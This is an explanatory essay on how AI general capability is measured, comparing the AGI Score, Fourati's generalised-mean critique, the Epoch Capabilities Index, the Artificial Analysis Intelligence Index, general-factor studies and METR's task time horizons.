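A typical graduate would lose points in many places. Full marks for mathematics require multivariable calculus, and full marks for induction require the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices. One memory task is to recall 10 to 20 words after two days with at least 90 per cent accuracy, which few people could do without a special technique. Visual processing includes producing short videos, which nobody can do without tools. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that human tests include nothing like this, but they include it because they think turning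 ideas into new images is an important part of general intelligence today.

"A Definition of AGI" reports no total score for any actual person, so we can't tell from GPT-5's score of 57 per cent how far it was from a well-educated adult. If well-educated adults average 80 per cent, the gap is 23 points rather than 43.

### Equal weights and the choice of abilities

In people, skill at unfamiliar problems predicts performance on many other mental tests. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this may not hold for AI, so they give every broad ability the same weight. This is reasonable when it's unclear which abilities matter most, but it has strange results. Moving a mouse quickly is worth one point, the same as planning, and transcribing speech is worth four points, twice as much as deduction.

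Modest changes in the weights don't change the total much. If memory storage counted double, GPT-5 would score 57 out of 110, or 52 per cent. Without speed and hearing, it would score 48 out of 80, or 60 per cent. But the list of skills matters more than these examples show, because the ten abilities overlap. Vision counts under visual processing, working memory, reasoning and speed, so a model that can't see loses points in several places.

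*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* distinguishes the psychological theory behind the score from the choices made in applying it to AI. Aguilera Briones notes that the theory originated independently, so nobody designed it to produce a particular verdict about AI. But the score's inventors chose how to adapt human tests to machines, how to weight the abilities and how to combine the results, and evidence for the theory doesn't support those choices. He adds that the definition doesn't state whether a system may wait for instructions or has to act on its own.

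The theory doesn't settle which abilities to test, either. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), another framework for judging AI, draws on the same theory but measures generality in only five areas: quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning, plus a combined sensory and motor area. It leaves memory and speed to a separate evaluation. GPT-5 scored lowest on memory storage and speed in the AGI Score, so it would probably look more general under this framework.

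Hendrycks and colleagues list most of these limits themselves. They say that their weights are one of many reasonable sets and that their examples are tied to English. They warn that the total could be misleading, because a system that scored 90 per cent overall but zero on memory storage would be severely limited. They therefore recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

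*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), an essay published with the paper, was less cautious. Its subtitle claims that the new framework suggests "we're already halfway to AGI" and that the rest will mostly take ordinary research and engineering. In a later note on the essay, Adam Khoja, who also co-wrote the paper, gave a 50 per cent chance that some system would reach an AGI Score of at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030.

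The table gives only limited support for "halfway". GPT-5's total was 30 points higher than GPT-4's, but the scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't change. Those three abilities account for 23 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked. Progress on the other seven is weak evidence of how soon these three will improve.

### Fourati's stricter average

Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest part, yet they add up the ten ability scores. Fourati (2025) objects to this mismatch in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. He calls the problem compensability, the degree to which a combined score lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A plain average is highly compensatory, since ten extra points for mathematics fully offset ten fewer for memory.

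Fourati uses a family of averages, the generalised mean, in which a single number *p* controls how much compensation is possible. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the formula is:

((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) ÷ *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of all the scores multiplied together. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, *n* divided by the sum of 1/*s* for each score. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. If all the scores are equal, every value of *p* gives the same result, but the more uneven they are, the faster the result drops as *p* falls.

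The table shows an invented system that scores 90 and 10 on two abilities, alongside Fourati's results for the two real models.

| *p* | Mean | Scores of 90 and 10 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 50 | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | | 40 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 | Geometric | 30 | 0 | 16 |
| −0.5 | | 22.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the range | | 31.5 | 7 | 24 |

Fourati starts from the paper's printed total of 58 per cent for GPT-5. He considers the arithmetic mean too generous and the harmonic mean too harsh, so he averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This gives 7 per cent for GPT-4 and 24 per cent for GPT-5.

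He has a point about the plain average. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in memory storage would score about 38 per cent by the same method, compared with 90 per cent on the AGI Score. Hendrycks and colleagues were worried about this case, and a reader could at least tell from a score of 38 per cent that something was badly wrong.

### What to put in place of a zero

A geometric mean multiplies the scores, so one zero makes the whole result zero. A harmonic mean would require dividing by zero. Fourati therefore replaces every zero with 0.000001, which he describes as the smallest competence a test could detect. GPT-5 has one zero, so its result depends heavily on the replacement value.

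The following arithmetic is not in Fourati's paper. With GPT-5's scores written as proportions from 0 to 1, and 0.4 for working memory, the nine scores above zero give:

0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 0.00726

Multiplying this by 0.000001 and taking the tenth root gives 0.153, or about 15 per cent. With a floor of 0.01, the result is 0.386, or about 39 per cent. GPT-5's two scores differ only because of the floor, and no experiment shows which floor is right. The tests are scored in whole points out of ten, so they can't distinguish an ability of 0.01 from one of 0.000001.

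The formula in Fourati's paper uses scores from 0 to 100, with the same floor of 0.000001. Applied as written, it would give GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 10 per cent. The paper's figure of 16 per cent fits a scale from 0 to 1.

His final average also depends on the floor. With a floor of 0.01, GPT-5 would score about 36 per cent instead of 24. The range of *p* has an even larger effect. The negative values of *p* contribute almost nothing when the profile contains a zero and the floor is the tiny one he uses, so averaging over only the values from 0 to 1 would give about 46 per cent.

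Small changes in the tests can also have a very large effect on the geometric mean. If GPT-5 had earned a single point for memory storage, perhaps by remembering a user's preferences, its AGI Score would have risen from 57 to 58 per cent and its geometric mean from 15 to 49 per cent. Combining storage and retrieval, which McGrew's list of 16 treats as one ability, would have a similar effect. GPT-5 would then score 2 out of 10 for long-term memory and zero for none of the nine remaining abilities, and its geometric mean would be 54 per cent.

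Fourati then applies geometric means within each ability, which lowers GPT-5's score for hearing from 60 per cent to nearly zero. Yet GPT-5 had full marks for transcribing speech and two of the three points for its voice. It lost the rest on rhythm, music and distinguishing the sounds in words. Fourati concludes that even 24 per cent is an upper limit on GPT-5's general competence. I find this hard to accept, because a person with no ear for music can still hear well for most purposes.

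The same difficulty arises with the ten main abilities. A blind adult would score zero on visual processing, so her AGI Score would be at most 90 per cent, but her geometric mean with Fourati's floor would be at most 25 per cent. Few people would accept 25 per cent as a measure of her general intelligence. Fourati notes that human abilities tend to rise and fall together and that a poor working memory can hold back reasoning. This supports treating some abilities as essential, but not all ten.

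### Is agreement with ARC-AGI-2 evidence?

Fourati offers some support for his measure from other benchmarks. On the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles, the Pro version of GPT-5 scored about 18 per cent, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored about 10. Both are closer to the 24 per cent his measure gives GPT-5 than to the arithmetic mean of 58. GPT-4 scored about 6 per cent on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, close to the 7 per cent his measure gives it.

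This is very weak evidence. One figure is the share of puzzles solved and the other averages the results of several averaging methods, so there is no reason to expect them to match even if both are good measures. Each model is also compared on a different benchmark, and two close pairs could easily be a coincidence. With a floor of 0.01, GPT-5 would score 36 per cent, twice the Pro version's puzzle score.

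GPT-5's two low results also have different causes. Its average is low mainly because it scored zero for memory storage, but solving an ARC puzzle doesn't require remembering anything between sessions. The model that led ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026 scored 92.5 per cent. If it still had a zero for memory storage, it could not score above about 38 per cent on Fourati's measure, and the two results would no longer agree.

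Fourati's own paper contains another mismatch, in a second test that applies the method to 17 public benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gets 67 per cent overall but scored 31.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, one of the 17. Better evidence would come from scoring many models and checking whether Fourati's measure predicts their performance on long, varied work more accurately than the plain average does.

The second test shows his method working on scores with no zeros, so the floor has no effect. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean on the 17 benchmarks than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 58 per cent against 57. The harmonic mean reverses the order, with about 11 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 17 for Claude. GPT-5.1 scored only 3.5 per cent on a test of understanding computer screens, while Claude scored 36.2, a difference that would matter to anyone who wanted an assistant to operate a computer.

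But the harmonic mean gives even more weight to a set of very hard competition problems, on which GPT-5.1 scored 1.0 per cent and Claude 1.6. Most educated adults would probably solve none of them. Penalising low scores makes sense only if a low score means the same thing on every test. The AGI Score is at least meant to measure each ability against a human standard. A collection of public benchmarks has no common standard, so a low score on one of them may only mean that the test was hard.

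## Composite indices and the evidence for a general factor

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a composite index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Public benchmarks differ so much in difficulty that a plain average of a model's scores depends heavily on which benchmarks it was tested on, and few models were tested on the same ones. The ECI addresses this by estimating each benchmark's difficulty from the scores themselves.

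### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The method comes from item response theory, a set of statistical techniques for comparing pupils who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to AI models. Google DeepMind paid for the study, and two of its researchers co-wrote it. The study used 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible if every model had taken every benchmark.

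They give each model an ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. A model's expected score on a benchmark is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

When a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50 per cent. The score approaches 100 per cent for much abler models and 0 for much weaker ones, and the benchmark's slope determines how fast it changes with ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. To go from 20 to 80 per cent, a model needs about 35 extra points of ability on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI's steeper slope means it clearly separates models whose ability is close to its difficulty but is nearly useless for comparing others.

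An invented example shows how the formula compares models that have no test in common. An old model scores 50 per cent on an easy test, and a new model scores 50 per cent on a hard one. A third model scores 88 per cent on the easy test and 12 per cent on the hard one. Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.1. The third model's ability is then 20 points above the easy test's difficulty, since 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.1 × 20)) ≈ 0.88, and 20 points below the hard test's difficulty, so the hard test is 40 points harder than the easy one. A score of 50 per cent means that a model's ability equals the test's difficulty, so the new model's ability is 40 points higher than the old one's. The formula predicts that the old model would score about 2 per cent on the hard test.

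With real data, nobody knows the slopes beforehand, so a computer adjusts the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores fit the actual ones as well as possible.

The benchmark scores determine only the relative distances between models. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The scale has no natural zero, no maximum and no mark for human ability, so nobody can tell from an ECI of 160 how close a model is to AGI.

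Epoch AI now reports a range of plausible values with each model's score. It includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent, because scores near either end give little information about the model's ability. A model that scores 0, for example, could be slightly too weak for the test or far too weak.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

| Model | Date | ECI |
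|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 (set by hand) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (set by hand) |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The figures for GPT-4 and o1 come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the one for Astra comes from Epoch AI's September page on that model. According to the news site ProPakistani, Claude Fable 5 took first place from GPT-5.5 Pro, 161 to 160. Scores can differ slightly between editions because Epoch AI refits the whole statistical model whenever new results come in, which shifts the scores even of AI models whose own results haven't changed.

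Ho and colleagues score GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, on a scale where one unit is worth roughly 24 ECI points. They found that the best models gained about 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards, or about 8 and 16 ECI points a year. At the faster rate, the top ECI score would rise from GPT-5's 150 to about 168 in September 2026, very close to Astra's 167.

The forecast held up well, but the acceleration is less certain than the two rates suggest. The later rate was 1.95 times the earlier one, just under the twofold increase that Ho and colleagues had set as their threshold for detecting an acceleration. When they ran the same procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38 per cent of the time on average.

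Comparing speeds of progress also requires a point to mean the same thing all along the scale. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This follows from the particular S-shaped curve chosen. A different curve might fit the scores about as well but stretch one end of the scale, which would change the apparent speed of progress.

### How much the index can predict

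The formula predicts individual scores fairly well, which suggests that one number per model is not a bad description. It explains 71 per cent of the variation in scores on average for benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81 per cent for those with more than 40. The formula was fitted to these same scores, so the figures somewhat overstate how well it predicts.

A better check uses data that weren't used to build the scale. METR estimates the length of task each model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. Ho and colleagues used about 60 per cent of the models in METR's data to work out how task length relates to ability on their scale, then tested the result on the rest. Ability explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of task length. Most single benchmarks explained less, with a median of 62 per cent among the 18 with enough data. FrontierMath reached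 97 per cent, but on only about ten models, and a close fit is much more likely to occur by chance with so few.

Some models do better or worse on particular benchmarks than the formula predicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks that mix text with other media. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. A model with an overall score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well at mathematics as one would expect of a model with an overall score of 160.

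People choose which benchmarks to include, and each one's weight is then calculated statistically. Ho and colleagues say their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any new results. A field with many popular benchmarks therefore counts for more than a field with few. They think fitting the statistical model to individual questions would help, but only total scores are available for many benchmarks.

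Epoch AI lists other weaknesses. A highly specialised model may score low even if it is excellent in its own field. Developers may choose which results to publish, which is one reason Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, and there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far behind those models are.

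### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method. It gives the models the same tests and publishes a weighted average of the scores, the Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* divides the tests into knowledge work, coding, science and a general category, each weighted 25 per cent. In a gallery of models by the machine-learning writer Raschka, Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 in the four categories and 26.0 overall, which is their average apart from rounding.

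This makes a score easy to explain, but the score is meaningful only within one version of the index. When version 4.0 replaced three older tests in January 2026, the top score dropped from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed one and shifted the weights towards tasks in which a model works as an agent. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1, which introduced better grading models and raised scores slightly. The same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 61 on version 4.1.1 and 53 on version 4.3, which came out in September.

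Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index appeared on 28 October. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, it has nine tests, and 60 per cent of the weight rests on private questions or hidden answers. Coding accounts for a quarter of the total, with 15 per cent for FrontierCode 2.0 and 10 per cent for Terminal-Bench 4.0. FrontierCode has 132 tasks from open-source projects. Unlike SWE-bench, it assesses whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's change, and one serious fault reduces the task's score to zero.

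The new contents also changed the gaps between models. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5. That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had not yet been released for download, and those that had were 26 points behind. IT之家 attributes the wider gap to developers who had tuned their models to public questions. That is plausible, but version 5 also gives more weight to agent tasks, and the total scores don't show how much each factor contributed.

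By late November the firm had reached version 5.0.1. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives Claude Fable 5.2 the top score, 65. This lead depends on how long the model is allowed to reason. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that Fable 5.2 leads at its maximum reasoning setting, but the top models are tied at 62 one setting lower. For Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest and highest settings differ by 23 points, and the cost per task rises from about one dollar to ten.

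Epoch AI's index (the ECI) and the Intelligence Index can rank the same models in opposite orders. In July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, the Intelligence Index put Claude Opus 5 first with 61, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. On the ECI, Sol came first, followed by Fable 5 with 161 and Opus 5 with 159. A one-point difference on either scale means little, but headlines about "the most capable model" usually rest on gaps of about this size.

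Artificial Analysis has since conceded that its main index can't track progress over the years. With version 5 it released a separate Progress Index, which places models released since November 2022 on one continuous scale, using a method partly based on Epoch AI's.

### What any rule for combining scores gives up

One could avoid arguments about weights by using only the order of the models on each test. Suppose that models A and B take three tests. A wins the first two and B wins the third, so A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. A leads. Now two more models, C and D, take the same tests:

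| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Ranks | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 70 | 50 | 1, 1, 4 | 2.00 |
| B | 70 | 65 | 58 | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 |
| C | 40 | 45 | 56 | 3, 3, 2 | 2.67 |
| D | 30 | 35 | 53 | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 |

B now leads, though A's and B's scores have not changed. C and D are worse than B on every test, but on the third test they come between B and A and push A from second place to fourth. A company could exploit this by releasing a couple of weak models that beat its rival on one test.

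The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem has no complete solution. Suppose a rule combines voters' rankings of three or more candidates into one consistent ranking. If the rule respects unanimous agreement, and its order of A and B depends only on how the voters order A and B, then a single voter decides every outcome. In benchmarking, the tests are the voters and the models are the candidates. Comparing two models at a time by counting the tests each one wins ignores all other models, but it can produce a cycle. If three tests rank the models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B on two tests, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

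Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt (2024) applied Arrow's theorem to AI benchmarks in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treating models as candidates and tests as voters. The theorem covers only rules that use rankings, so they also examined benchmarks that average scores. In both kinds of benchmark, they found that the more the tests disagreed about the order of the models, the more easily a trivial change altered the overall ranking. This is a problem for measuring general ability, because a good test of generality should include largely unrelated tasks.

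Average scores solve the problem in the table, because A has 64.7 and B has 64.3 whichever other models take part. But averaging assumes that a point is worth the same on every test. Suppose the third test has 100 questions and its makers drop 40 easy ones that every model got right. A now has 10 out of 60 (16.7 per cent) and B has 18 out of 60 (30 per cent). The averages become 53.6 for A and 55.0 for B, so B leads, although neither model's answers have changed. Benchmark makers often make changes like this, with good reason, when a test becomes too easy.

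Epoch AI's method accounts for differences in difficulty, but each new model changes the estimated difficulties and slopes, and therefore every other model's score. In practice the shifts are slight, but they could reverse a close ranking. Artificial Analysis has the same problem to a small degree, because one of its tests produces an Elo rating, which depends on the opponents a model has faced. Raschka notes that the firm freezes the rating it uses in the official total.

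Both indices also let strength in one area make up for weakness in another, which Fourati tried to limit with his generalised mean. How much of this to allow depends on what the score is for, so no formula can settle it.

### How much the tests have in common

If all the tests ranked AI models in the same order, any sensible rule for combining their scores would give that order too. Researchers have therefore looked for a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in the models' scores across many tests. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed such a factor for human intelligence in 1904.

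The first dimension is usually a weighted sum of the test scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. With four tests, this sum captures 100 per cent of the variation if the tests are perfectly correlated and about 25 per cent if they are uncorrelated. When every pair of the four has the same correlation *r*, the share is (1 + 3*r*) ÷ 4, so a correlation of 0.9 gives 92.5 per cent. For human test batteries, the share is typically 40 to 60 per cent.

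David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) carried out the largest study of this kind. Krakauer reports that they analysed 591 language models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that explained about 66 per cent of the variance. Krakauer's own figure is 90 per cent, based on 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, two mathematics tests and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

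These high correlations are weaker evidence for general ability than they appear, because some of the agreement comes from the passage of time. Among schoolchildren of different ages, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Similarly, a 2025 model beats a 2023 model at nearly everything, so scores on any two tests will correlate across the whole period even if progress on one has nothing to do with progress on the other.

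Krakauer checked this by fitting a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model was above or below it. The first dimension's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and the average correlation between tests fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Models that were good for their date on one test still tended to be good for their date on the others, which is better evidence for a general factor than the original 90 per cent.

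Correcting for release date still leaves model size as an obvious common influence. Developers release large, expensive models and small, cheap ones in the same month, and the large ones usually score higher across benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that ability on their scale rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. Comparing models of similar date and training cost would be more informative than correcting for date alone.

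### Did the general factor decline?

The title of Krakauer's paper, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, refers to a change in the factor over time. He divided the models into four periods and analysed four benchmarks in each:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First dimension's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
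| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks the factor peaked while every company was following the same recipe of larger models and more data, then weakened as companies specialised and reasoning models such as o1 arrived. This could well be true, but three to eight models per period are far too few to show it.

To see how large the first dimension's share could be by chance, Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores on each test, which destroys any real connection between the tests, and recalculated it. With seven models and four tests, the share still came to 64 per cent or more in one shuffle out of twenty. The last period has only four models, so chance could produce an even larger share, and he could not run the check on it. The 64 per cent therefore doesn't establish that the factor survived into the reasoning era, let alone how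 much it shrank. Krakauer acknowledges that a possible second factor in that period is equally uncertain.

He is more confident in a fall from 92 to 77 per cent between the two middle periods, on five benchmarks, because models released within a few months of one another share little of the general upward trend. But this compares seven models with seven others, and he didn't test whether the difference could be due to chance.

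Saturation is another possible explanation. By late 2024 the best models all scored near the top of several of these tests, so the remaining differences between their scores may have been largely noise. Because noise on one test doesn't correlate with noise on another, the first dimension would shrink even if the models' underlying abilities were as closely connected as before.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, in which progress in one area comes at the expense of another. When he subtracted the first dimension from the scores, seven of the ten correlations between tests turned negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of this effect comes from the subtraction itself. The first dimension gives the five tests nearly equal weight, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, so a model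 that is above its average on one test has to be below it on others. If the remaining scores are equally large on all five tests, the average correlation is −0.25 whatever the models are like. A model that improved at everything, but most of all at mathematics, would look as if its gains in mathematics had come at the expense of programming.

Epoch AI also analysed what remains after the first dimension, using many more benchmarks. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham used essentially the same data as the ECI. Ho and colleagues summarise his finding as two dimensions that explain most of the variance. The first is roughly what the ECI measures. The second separates models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, as Claude models often are, from those with the opposite pattern, and Burnham named it after Claude. The caution about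 arithmetic applies here too, since "weak" means weak relative to the model's overall level. But the pattern matches the errors that Ho and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench, and the way Anthropic trains its models is a plausible cause.

### A summary or a cause

A general factor can be a useful summary even if it doesn't correspond to anything inside the model. A price index summarises thousands of prices, but it doesn't cause any of them to rise. Psychologists disagree about whether the general factor in human test scores is more than a summary. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy that people use in every task. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor also appears if each test draws on a different but overlapping sample of many small abilities, none of them general.

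For AI models, the evidence supports summarising benchmark scores with one number. The scores are correlated, and one number predicts most of them reasonably well, even after correcting both findings for release date. Nobody has shown that a single ability produces this pattern. Model size, similar training data and developers working on all the popular benchmarks at once would also produce it. A single ability responsible for nearly everything would also be hard to reconcile with the way Claude and Gemini models depart from the formula in opposite directions.

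The factor also depends on the choice of tests more than a basic ability should. Human factors from separately designed test batteries correlate at above 0.95. In Krakauer's five-test analysis, HumanEval has about the same weight in the first dimension as every other test, 0.45. When he adds a sixth test, a harder version of MMLU, its weight drops to 0.20. Only nine models had taken all six, so this may be a fluke, but it gives no reason to think that the factor is the same from one set of tests to the next. (He makes more of a rotation of 6.4 degrees in the factor's direction when one Chinese model, DeepSeek V3, joins the sample. On a scale where 90 degrees means no relation at all, that is a small change.)

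Ilić and Gignac cautiously call the general factor they found "artificial general achievement" because it resembles crystallised intelligence, which is a person's acquired knowledge and skills. They found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

A single number is therefore justified for tracking the progress of general-purpose language models on the kinds of test it includes, preferably with a margin of error and separate scores for the main fields. It is a poor guide to abilities those tests don't cover. GPT-5 had the highest score on Ho and colleagues' scale in 2025 but scored zero for long-term memory storage in the AGI Score. In July 2026, when the ECI was at record levels, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced EBR-bench, a benchmark that uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems learn from experience, and reported that they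 struggled.

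## Task length and paid work as measures

A point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has no meaning outside the index. METR, whose data Ho and colleagues used to check that index, instead measures AI models in hours of human work. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test models on the kind of work that employers and clients pay for. All three measures are closer than exams to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which mentions economically valuable work.

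### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script from a list of four files. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a trading simulator run thirty times faster takes eight hours. A program can mark every task.

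Kwa and colleagues then paid skilled professionals, with an average of about five years' experience, to do the tasks. They recorded more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so attempts of two and eight hours give a length of four hours. For 21 tasks without human timings, the researchers estimated the length.

Each model tries each task about eight times, and every run counts as a success or a failure. A computer then fits a curve to the results:

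*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. METR fits *h* and *β* to the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50 per cent, so *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon. The slope *β* determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80 per cent.

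METR uses the same S-shaped curve as Epoch AI, but bases a task's difficulty on how long people need to complete it rather than on how well AI models do on it.

### Claude Opus 4.5 as an example

In December 2025 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50 per cent success and 27 minutes for 80 per cent. These two figures are enough to recover the whole curve of success rate against task length, though the arithmetic below is not METR's.

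With natural logarithms, the formula makes the odds of success (*h* ÷ *t*) to the power *β*. An 80 per cent chance is odds of 4 to 1, so at 27 minutes (289 ÷ 27)^*β* = 4, which gives *β* ≈ 0.585. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds by about two-thirds. For a 16-hour task, or 960 minutes, the odds are (289 ÷ 960)^0.585 ≈ 0.5, so the model should succeed about one time in three.

GPT-5 makes a useful comparison. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, gives METR's estimates for it as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. The same calculation yields these success rates:

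| Task length | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 91% |
| 30 minutes | 78% | 79% |
| 2 hours | 53% | 63% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 43% |
| 16 hours | 17% | 33% |

Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon is more than twice GPT-5's, but its 80 per cent horizon is only two minutes longer. The 50 per cent figure alone would not show that Opus 4.5, the newer model, was much better at long tasks but barely more reliable on short ones.

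A horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long the model works on them. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. The 50 per cent success rate is an average across tasks of similar length, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

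Whether a 50 per cent success rate is good enough depends on how hard the work is to check. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours. If checking the AI's attempt takes one hour, trying the AI first takes the person five hours on average, because half the time they must also spend eight hours doing the task by hand. If checking takes five hours, the average is nine, which is longer than doing the task without the AI. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a page on Gary Marcus's blog, puts the threshold for commercial use without human checks somewhere between 95 and 99.9 per cent. Opus 4.5's fitted curve reaches 95 per cent at a task length of about two minutes, but that figure is unreliable. Kwa and colleagues say they have too few tasks to measure horizons at such high success rates.

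### The trend, and what happens above 16 hours

The 50 per cent horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that it doubled every 207 days over that period, with a margin of error of 166 to 240 days. They suspected that progress had sped up in 2024.

METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. The horizon on this set had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, lowering some recent estimates by up to 20 per cent. In later estimates, the doubling time was about four months.

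The rate of growth is more certain than any one model's horizon. If the tasks are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the trend hardly changes. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis treating the human times as less certain and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10 per cent. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported five hours might be anywhere from about two hours to eleven and a half.

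METR estimates how long a task takes people by averaging only the successful attempts, although in the original study people failed in nearly half of their attempts at the longer tasks. This understates the difficulty of tasks that most people fail, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures lengthens the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, that would create a more serious bias because it could also change the doubling time, but nobody outside METR has the data to test this.

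METR reached a different limit in May 2026, when it estimated that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. METR had few tasks that long, and testers need plenty of tasks that a model fails in order to find the length at which it fails half the time.

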